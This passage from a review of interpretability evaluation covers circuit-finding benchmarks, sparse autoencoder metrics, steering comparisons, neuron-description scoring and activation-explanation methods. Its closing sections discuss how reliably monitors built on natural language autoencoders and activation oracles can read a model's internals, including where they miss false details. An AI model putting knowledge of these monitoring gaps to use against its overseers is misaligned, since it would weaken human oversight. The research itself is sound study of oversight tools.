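Mueller and colleagues accept the point, and MIB addresses it by using the same counterfactual inputs for every method. This makes scores comparable, but it also favours methods that use the same kind of ablation as the test. On GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.28 with average values. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the counterfactual version finds circuits under nearly the same conditions in which MIB tests them. The gap therefore doesn't show that average values are worse in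 general. The benchmark can show which method best finds circuits for one precise question, so users with a different question may need a different ranking.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Fixing the ablation doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These two give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

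One study found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. The researchers also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for its variables, as in MIB's second track. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match one of them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Both algorithms had perfect matches.

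The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 for hidden layers of two neurons and 910,000 for layers of five. No network in this comparison had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter. If two explanations both predict what the model will do and how it will respond to changes, an engineer can use either. This seems right for many practical purposes. It is less convincing for safety, where the reason for looking inside a model is often to learn what it would do in untested situations. Two circuits that agree on all the test inputs may make different predictions in those situations.

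Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always identify a single explanation, because several circuits may be about equally small, and needing one more neuron is little reason to reject a different algorithm. Stricter tests might help, such as requiring researchers to account for every component they leave out. It is unclear how far the result applies to language models, which differ greatly from a network with six hidden neurons. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple valid circuits to disappear in larger networks should explain why. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

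In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two models work the same way without first settling on a description of either.

Their test creates variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. If the two models share an algorithm, the answer should be yes about half the time. If they don't, it should nearly always be yes. With *s* for the number of times the answer is yes in *n* rounds of two comparisons each, the score is

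congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|,

which is 1 when *s* = *n* (half of the comparisons) and 0 when *s* = 2*n* (all of them).

Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 small transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had built the models to use six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. On the apple-sentence task, congruity averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found that the two families solve the task differently.

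This could save a lot of work, since researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one that works the same way. But the test doesn't identify which of the 85 XOR circuits is the right one. Creating the variants also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so for language models, any errors in the circuits that researchers have already found will carry over into the test.

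### Finding variables the model does not have

DAS looks for variables along linear directions. Models may not store everything that way, and the failure to find the carry is a reason to try more flexible maps, such as neural networks that transform the activations before the swap. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions and with no limit on the map's flexibility, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task.

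The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer. The activation then identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can work out any variable from it, whether or not the model ever computes that variable. The second is that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. The map can then make every swap produce whatever the algorithm requires. Both assumptions seem close to true of real language models.

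A proof that a map exists doesn't show that it can be learned from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They used Pythia models and a simple algorithm for the apple-sentence task, with one variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of almost 100% on new examples, even when the models' parameters were random. These maps also aligned the algorithm with trained models too small to do the task. In those cases the map had learned the task, and the high score was not evidence of how the model worked. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task.

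This casts doubt on the shared task's best results for causal variables, as Arad and colleagues acknowledge. They call for more checks that the non-linear entries found variables the models really use. The problem may be milder here than in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. The entry with the extra neural network used it only during training. The simpler entry, with a single non-linear function, did about as well on RAVEL but failed to find the carry, so it evidently can't find just any variable it looks for. Testing the more flexible entry on the carry would have been more informative, but the team didn't submit it for that task.

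A useful control would be to train the same kind of map on a copy of the model with random parameters. If the map scores just as high on that copy, the score is not evidence of what the trained model learned. Researchers had the same difficulty with probes and never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Searching only for linear directions avoids the worst of the problem, but it assumes that models store their variables that way. A linear method may therefore be unable to find the carry, while a non-linear one might find it even if it isn't there.

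## How are sparse autoencoders and steering methods compared?

Researchers compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with one another on SAEBench, which scores them on eight metrics. AxBench compares SAEs with other ways of detecting a concept in a text or steering a model towards it, including asking for it in the prompt. The papers on both benchmarks appeared in early 2025, and later work has disputed what the scores mean.

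### Why reconstruction and sparsity are not enough

An SAE's encoder determines how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction. Together they approximate an activation *x* as

*x̂* = Σⱼ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ + *b*,

where *z*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j*, *d*ⱼ is its direction and *b* is a constant. Researchers call the average number of active features L0, and they often report it alongside

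explained variance = 1 − E‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / E‖*x* − E[*x*]‖².

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than always returning the average activation.

An SAE can score well on both reconstruction and sparsity and still be useless. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited features, which could assign a separate feature to every activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, but it wouldn't explain anything.

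Feature absorption is a more realistic problem. Suppose an SAE has one feature for mammals and another for pigs. Both should be active on the word "pig", since every pig is a mammal. But the SAE can use one fewer active feature by adding the mammal information to the pig feature's direction and switching the mammal feature off for pigs. This improves sparsity without changing reconstruction, but it gives the mammal feature an exception that isn't apparent from its label.

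In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared how well SAEs reconstruct activations with how many of the underlying features they recover. They built artificial activations in 100 dimensions, each the sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known features. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance. One of the three, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of them, so recovering the features was possible. With more realistic frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%, almost all of which were very common features.

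These recovery rates are much lower than those on SynthSAEBench-16k, partly because the task is harder. The number of active features here is a fifth of the number of dimensions, compared with less than a twentieth in SynthSAEBench-16k. The score also counts every known feature, including the rarest. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise found that the SAEs with the best reconstruction did not have the best features.

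Good reconstruction does not guarantee stable features either. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that some TopK features look interpretable on the texts that activate them most but switch off when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. This mostly affects rare features. Features can become less reliable as an SAE gets larger, even while its reconstruction improves.

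### How SAEBench scores an SAE

SAEBench adds proxy metrics that come closer to what people want from an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues used it to test more than 200 SAEs of seven types, mostly on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Three of the metrics need labelled texts and small classifiers.

**Sparse probing** tests whether single features match known concepts. To test for French, for example, researchers find the *k* features whose average activity differs most between French and other texts. They train a probe on those features alone and measure its accuracy on new texts. If one feature means "French", the probe should be accurate even with *k* = 1.

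**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a deliberately biased probe. Researchers train it to recognise doctors from examples in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman, so it can use gender instead of profession. They then set the *N* features most associated with gender to zero and test the probe on balanced data. If *A* is accuracy, the score is

SCR = (*A*_after − *A*_biased) / (*A*_unbiased − *A*_biased),

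where *A*_unbiased belongs to a probe trained on data without the correlation. If removing the features raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and the unbiased probe reaches 90%, SCR is 15/30 = 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether an SAE represents related concepts with separate features. Researchers train a probe for each of several professions, then remove the *N* SAE features that matter most to one probe. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the others. If the nurse probe loses 20 percentage points and the other probes lose an average of 4, the score is 0.16.

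The other five metrics measure reconstruction, absorption, how well a language model can describe the features, whether swapping features changes one fact about a city without changing others (RAVEL), and unlearning. For unlearning, researchers set features related to dangerous biology to negative values. The model should then do worse on questions about that subject but not on other questions.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics at common sparsity levels, though they reconstructed activations only moderately well. Larger SAEs generally reconstructed activations better and had features that were easier to describe, but most types showed more absorption as they grew. Karvonen and colleagues warn against combining the metrics into one score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. They also found that the metrics based on labelled concepts gave quite different results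 on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because it represents those concepts poorly.

### The May 2026 audit

Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, audited the metrics that measure an SAE's overall quality, as well as sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The audit consists of three tests.

The first test measures each metric's noise. Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the scores came from the metric. He reports the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score. He calculates that, with one run per SAE, two SAEs' scores must differ by about 3.93 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically reliable.

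| Metric | Average score | Variation between seeds | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL (disentanglement score) | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

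TPP was even noisier at its usual setting of 10 features, where the variation reached 39%. The average score was only 0.025, and by Chanin's formula two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.04 to be told apart, which is more than the average score.

In the second test, Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 features removed, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. For two of four SAEs, SCR also fell at its usual setting of 10 features.

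He then checked whether the metrics could separate similar SAEs. He trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 metrics, counting each setting of a metric separately, showed a difference between versions that was clearly larger than chance. Of these seven, four measured reconstruction, two were settings of sae-probes, and one was a RAVEL score. On many of the remaining metrics, a different version scored best with each seed.

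The metrics also ranked the SAEs differently. Chanin measured the agreement between rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, and left out the noisiest metrics. The average was 0.44 for four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the four similar ones. Even sparse probing's own results for 1 and 10 features gave different rankings, with a correlation of −0.4.

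Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because if four SAEs are about equally good, they have no true ranking. But new SAE designs usually differ from old ones by small changes like these, so researchers who test each version once may be choosing between them at random.

The third test is whether the metrics measure the right thing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k, whose true features are known, and compared each SAE's scores with how well it had recovered the features' directions. Sparse probing did fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 on its most realistic tasks. TPP's correlation was about zero at its usual setting. SCR's correlation was 0.65 at 10 features but −0.64 at 500, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores at 500. Even at 10 features, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

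Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is very strong, since it failed all three tests at or near its usual settings. The case against SCR with 10 features is weaker, because its correlation of 0.65 is comparable to some of sparse probing's results. But in variants of the artificial dataset, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, and users of a real model can't know which of these variants applies to them.

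Dropping the two metrics leaves a gap, as another of Chanin's experiments shows. He shuffled the directions of an SAE's features, so that each feature was active at the right times but pointed the wrong way:

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random SAE with the same sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
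| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The first three metrics depend only on when features are active, so they did not detect the damage at all. They include sae-probes, which Chanin considers the most reliable metric. Of the metrics he still accepts, only RAVEL and reconstruction test the features' directions, which matter for steering.

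The audit also weakens SAEBench's best-known result, the lead of Matryoshka SAEs, because two of the five metrics on which they came first were SCR and TPP. Their lead on the other three may still be real. They also recovered features well on SynthSAEBench-16k, though not in Korznikov and colleagues' harder test. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a September survey, recommends keeping SAEBench's individual measurements, with their uncertainty, but not treating its ranking as validated. Researchers still use the benchmark's code. For example, *C²R* (2026) uses it to evaluate a new way of training SAEs that aims to reduce absorption.

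### Interpretable features from random networks

A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it should not find any learned concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each model's parameters with random numbers of the same average size and spread, then trained SAEs on its activations. A language model described each feature and used the description to predict which words would activate it. In many settings, these predictions were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones.

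The predictions fell to about chance only in a control that gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared. This may be because even a random network treats the same word consistently, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on, say, the word "school". That feature is easy to describe, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues found some support for this by measuring how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

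*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ,

where *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token *t*. A feature that responds to a single token has *H* = 0, and one that responds equally to eight has *H* = 3. In trained models, this spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, it was generally lower and did not grow in this way.

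The result therefore counts against the metric more than against SAEs. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. They also suggest that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly, since such a network can preserve patterns already in language.

Bricken and colleagues had found clear differences between trained and random one-layer language models in 2023, and another group had found them with models trained on chess. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models, which fits Bricken's result. They argue that chess is a poor comparison because most concepts in language are rare, while useful chess concepts need not be. None of this makes the metric reliable for larger language models, where researchers most need it.

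Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights. In a third, they trained everything but required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored nearly as well as normal ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

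However, each of these SAEs did learn something. The limit of 0.8 leaves a lot of room to learn, because a direction can stay that close to its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a completely unrelated target. That is high for a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions have a similarity close to zero. Chanin's fully random SAE did clearly worse than a trained one on every metric. Together, the two experiments suggest that the metrics can distinguish a trained SAE from a fully random one, but often not from a partly random one.

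### How AxBench compares steering methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with other methods for detecting concepts and steering models. It tests detection and steering at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, for eight tasks in total. Each task uses 500 concepts taken from the automatic labels of existing SAE features.

The detection task tests whether a method can recognise texts that contain the concept. A language model wrote the texts, including difficult negative examples that use a related word in a different sense. The score is AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

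For steering, the model has to answer ordinary instructions while working in the concept. Most of the methods that act on activations add a multiple of a direction *w* to them:

*h*′ = *h* + α*w*.

If the steering strength α is too low, the concept does not appear in the text, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. Wu and colleagues therefore tried 14 strengths, chose the one that worked best on half of the instructions, and tested it on the other half.

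Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*),

or zero if any of the three scores is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. In an example from a later study, researchers steered a model towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly and then added a warning about excessive drinking, which earned 1.5. The same model, steered towards China, recommended sights in Beijing to someone who had asked about Montgomery, Alabama. It got full marks for the concept but zero overall, because it had ignored the question.

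These are the average scores for the main methods:

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model what to do | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra parameters | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
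| SAE | Uses the feature whose label is the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Uses the feature that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was by far the best at steering, and SAEs were not competitive on either task. Prompting also gained the most from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to about 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while the SAE scores hardly changed.

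Choosing features with labelled examples (SAE-A) greatly improved detection, which suggests that many of the automatic labels were wrong or too vague. However, SAE-A's detection score of 0.917 was barely higher than the 0.914 scored by a classifier that only counts words, and the better features did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering was even clearer for the linear probe, which had one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores. A direction that detects a concept therefore does not always work for steering a model toward it.

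Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels partly explain the SAEs' poor results. These labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. If a feature's label is wrong, the SAE loses points for failing to produce a concept that the feature never represented.

### Did SAEs or supervision improve the scores?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had used the wrong features. Some features mainly detect patterns in the input, others mainly influence the output, and few do both. To find the second kind, they strengthened a feature while the model read a neutral phrase, then checked whether the words associated with the feature became more likely. They kept only the features with a large effect. With these features, the SAEs' steering scores on the two layers of Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench to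 0.546 and 0.470.

Not all of that gain came from the selection. When Arad and colleagues reran the test without it, they already got 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they used different instructions or the language model's judgements vary. The filter also seems to remove a concept along with its feature, which would leave an easier set of concepts than the other methods were tested on. Prompting still scored far higher, at about 1.07 on both layers.

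Later papers also found that the choice of feature matters. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) improved steering on three models by selecting features according to how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for producing it.

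Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) wrote the most direct reply, *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They replaced the automatic labels with tags people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They measured how often each feature was active in each post and looked for the tag it predicted best. They used only tags that appeared on at least 50 posts, removed features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each site.

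With these features and labels, SAEs steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench at several of the sites, but not as well as prompting. Filtering for effects on the output made only a modest difference. Features chosen by matching them to tags also steered better than random ones when both kept their original automatic labels, so the improvement did not come only from better labels.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven, however, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where it was tested on 500 often obscure concepts, but tested the SAEs on popular topics such as baseball. Prompting scored higher on these topics than on the original labels, probably because the topics are simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher too. The language model that judged the answers also made mistakes. For example, it gave an answer containing a comment in Spanish no credit for the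 concept "Spain".

The rebuttal does support SAEs in one important respect, because they learned the useful directions without any influence from the people who tagged the posts. Labels alone can't explain the result, since SAE-A also had labelled examples and steered no better than the ordinary SAE.

The main difference may be how the concepts were chosen. AxBench tested SAE-A on every concept in its list, whether or not the SAE had a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the best-matching pairs they found. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for the concept a user wants.

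It also removes much of the original reason for steering with SAEs, which was that they need no labels. Someone who already has thousands of tagged posts could train ReFT-r1 or LoRA on them directly. A fair test would give every method the same posts and concepts, including concepts with no obvious SAE feature. It would also need to cover other models, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it.

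## How are written descriptions of model internals scored?

Researchers usually score a written description of a neuron or SAE feature by testing how well it predicts when the neuron or feature is active. One language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes a description, such as "days of the week". A second model reads the description and some new passages, and predicts where the feature will be active. Researchers then compare its predictions with the real activations. SAEBench's automated interpretability metric works this way.

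### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In 2023 Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. For their simulation score, the second model predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each token. If *a*ᵢ is the real activation on token *i* and *c*ᵢ the predicted one, the score is their correlation,

*r* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − μ_a)(*c*ᵢ − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c),

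where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations over *n* tokens.

Simulation is expensive because the second model has to predict a number for every token, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced simpler tests. In detection, the second model predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it is given a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether the feature activates on those tokens. Scoring 100,000 features with a Llama model would cost about $600 by detection, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation.

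Fuzzing and detection reveal different faults. A description that names the right word but omits the context it has to appear in can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

A description can catch most true cases and still be much too broad. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 passages, nearly all of them about vaccines, and its description is "medicine":

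| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Description predicts "active" | 90 | 310 |
| Description predicts "inactive" | 10 | 9,590 |

Recall is 90%, because the description catches 90 of the 100 true cases. Precision is only 22.5%, because 310 of its 400 positive predictions are wrong. A detection test with 100 active and 100 inactive passages, the numbers Paulo and colleagues used, would hardly reveal this low precision, because the second model would get 90 of the active passages and about 97 of the inactive ones right, or 93% overall.

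### Do well-scored descriptions pass stricter tests?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of Bills and colleagues' descriptions, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of the neurons reached. They wrote new sentences containing words that fit each description and searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron. The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday".

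The original scores missed such errors because Bills and colleagues tested each description on the five passages that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the wrong description would nearly always get a perfect score.

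Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons affect the model's output in the way their descriptions suggest. For example, they ran the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replaced the activations of neurons described as representing years with the activations those neurons have when the year is 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the answer should become 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words worked much better, so the layers did contain neurons that affected the output.

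This result counts against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. It doesn't refute them as accounts of what activates a neuron, which is a separate claim. Paulo and colleagues therefore score descriptions of a feature's effects separately. They strengthen the feature while the model writes, and measure how much more likely a second model finds the description *z* after reading the altered text:

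*S* = E[log *p*(*z* | altered text)] − E[log *p*(*z* | normal text)].

One feature made the model write words about reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple description. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a low score for predicting activity doesn't mean a feature is meaningless.

### Checking the scores themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests whether metrics penalise descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. In its simplest example, a neuron is active on three pictures of pets and inactive on three of other animals. The label "animal" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, while "dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. A metric that uses only recall therefore gives "animal" the same score as the correct label, "pet".

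The paper turns this into two general checks. Both start from a correct description. The first randomly removes half of the inputs the description applies to, and the second adds random inputs until it applies to twice as many. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs where the description applies and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is true).

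Correlation passed on randomly chosen inputs but failed on the mixture of top and random passages that Bills and colleagues used. A detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages measures balanced accuracy, which failed the second check, as the "medicine" example would suggest. Most failures occurred when the concept was rare, which is a serious problem for SAE features because they are typically active in less than 0.01% of contexts. The paper treats its checks as a minimum requirement, so passing them does not prove that a metric is good.

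A metric also has to give similar results when researchers repeat the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the text collection, the random choice of passages, the model that writes the descriptions and their wording. They measured reliability as

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where the first variance is between features and the second is between repeated scores for the same feature. Values below 0.5 are poor. When only the random choice of passages changed, no metric scored above 0.35 on either of two models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, this choice accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%.

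Detection was the most stable metric. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed, which weakens the case for it based on human ratings. Average scores were steadier than those of individual features, which may be why Chanin found little variation between seeds in SAEBench's version. But the ten highest-scoring features in one random draw often overlapped with those in another no more than chance would predict, so choosing features to study by their scores may be largely random. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several draws and reporting the ICC.

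Description methods can also be tested on something whose workings are already known. *A Function Interpretation Benchmark for Evaluating Interpretability Methods* introduces FIND, a set of functions for testing the building blocks of automated interpretability. Researchers can compare an answer directly with the correct description instead of testing whether it predicts a sample of activations. As with planted circuits, success on these functions might not carry over to the less orderly units of a trained model.

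### Turning activations directly into words

Newer methods describe a whole activation in words rather than describing its features separately. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which a verbaliser turns an activation into a short text and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which researchers report as explained variance, as they do for SAEs. The paper's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

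Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some explanations by intervention. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", an NLA's explanation suggested that the model was planning to use "rabbit". They changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked only about half the time, with the model ending the line in "mouse" or "house".

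A text can be false and still allow a good reconstruction. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "French" for Spanish and "Spanish" for French, and the reconstructor had learned to reverse the swap. The score would be unchanged, but the text would mislead every reader. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this point in general. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to recover the activation, not whether its claims about the activation are true.

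False claims are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations usually get the theme right but may invent details, such as a particular king in a text about a dynasty. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reverses one claim at a time, measures how much worse the reconstruction gets, and finds that reconstruction can depend on a false claim. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeats the training on three open models and finds that invented claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

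### Inside information or a good guess?

An accurate description might still come from the wrong place. The describing model could work out the input text from the activation and then answer from its own general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions that earlier studies had used, such as which currency a country has. They compared two methods with a model that saw only the text:

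| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, which trains a model to answer questions about activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a prompt | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method had a higher average than the text-only model, so these questions can't show that a method reads anything beyond the input. Li and colleagues then trained a model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, that the describing model had not been trained on. Both methods scored zero. The facts may have been hard to find in the activations, since a linear probe reached only 18–38% on an easier version of the task. The reverse experiment, in which only the describing model was trained on the facts, is more convincing because that model still reported them from the other model's activations.

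*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) introduces AObench, a benchmark designed to be more resistant to this kind of guessing. The paper's changes to training raised an oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but the oracle still often invented details. The paper also shows that a test can easily underestimate an oracle. On one yes-or-no task, an older oracle nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 50%, but the relative probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the two kinds of case with an AUC of 0.83.

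Repeated sampling helps identify reliable answers. On a task where the oracle has to find a secret word, Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but left answers for only 19% of cases. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement over 20 samples gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers. However, checking for agreement can't catch a mistake that an oracle makes every time.

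*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides the best evidence that the descriptions contain information from inside the model. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, it was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model had picked up from the text but could not readily report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so a stronger model may not need the descriptions.

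Denamganaï's results are less encouraging. Monitors, mostly language models or an NLA's own reconstructor, had to choose a true account of a conversation over versions with one or two false details. The score is

gain = (score − floor) / (perfect score − floor),

where the floor is the score with shuffled evidence. A language model that read NLA explanations gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92–100% when it read the transcript. Other tests showed that the explanations do help identify which conversation an activation came from. They seem to convey the topic much better than the details.

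A transcript doesn't show whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, so an NLA could in principle help determine this. Bazzani and Mossing found that their NLAs stopped improving at this task early in training. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, which would fit Karvonen and colleagues' failure to improve such predictions. But Denamganaï found that this information was present in two other models, where a linear probe could detect the hint's influence in activations whose NLA explanations never mentioned it.

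### Predicting what a game-playing agent will do

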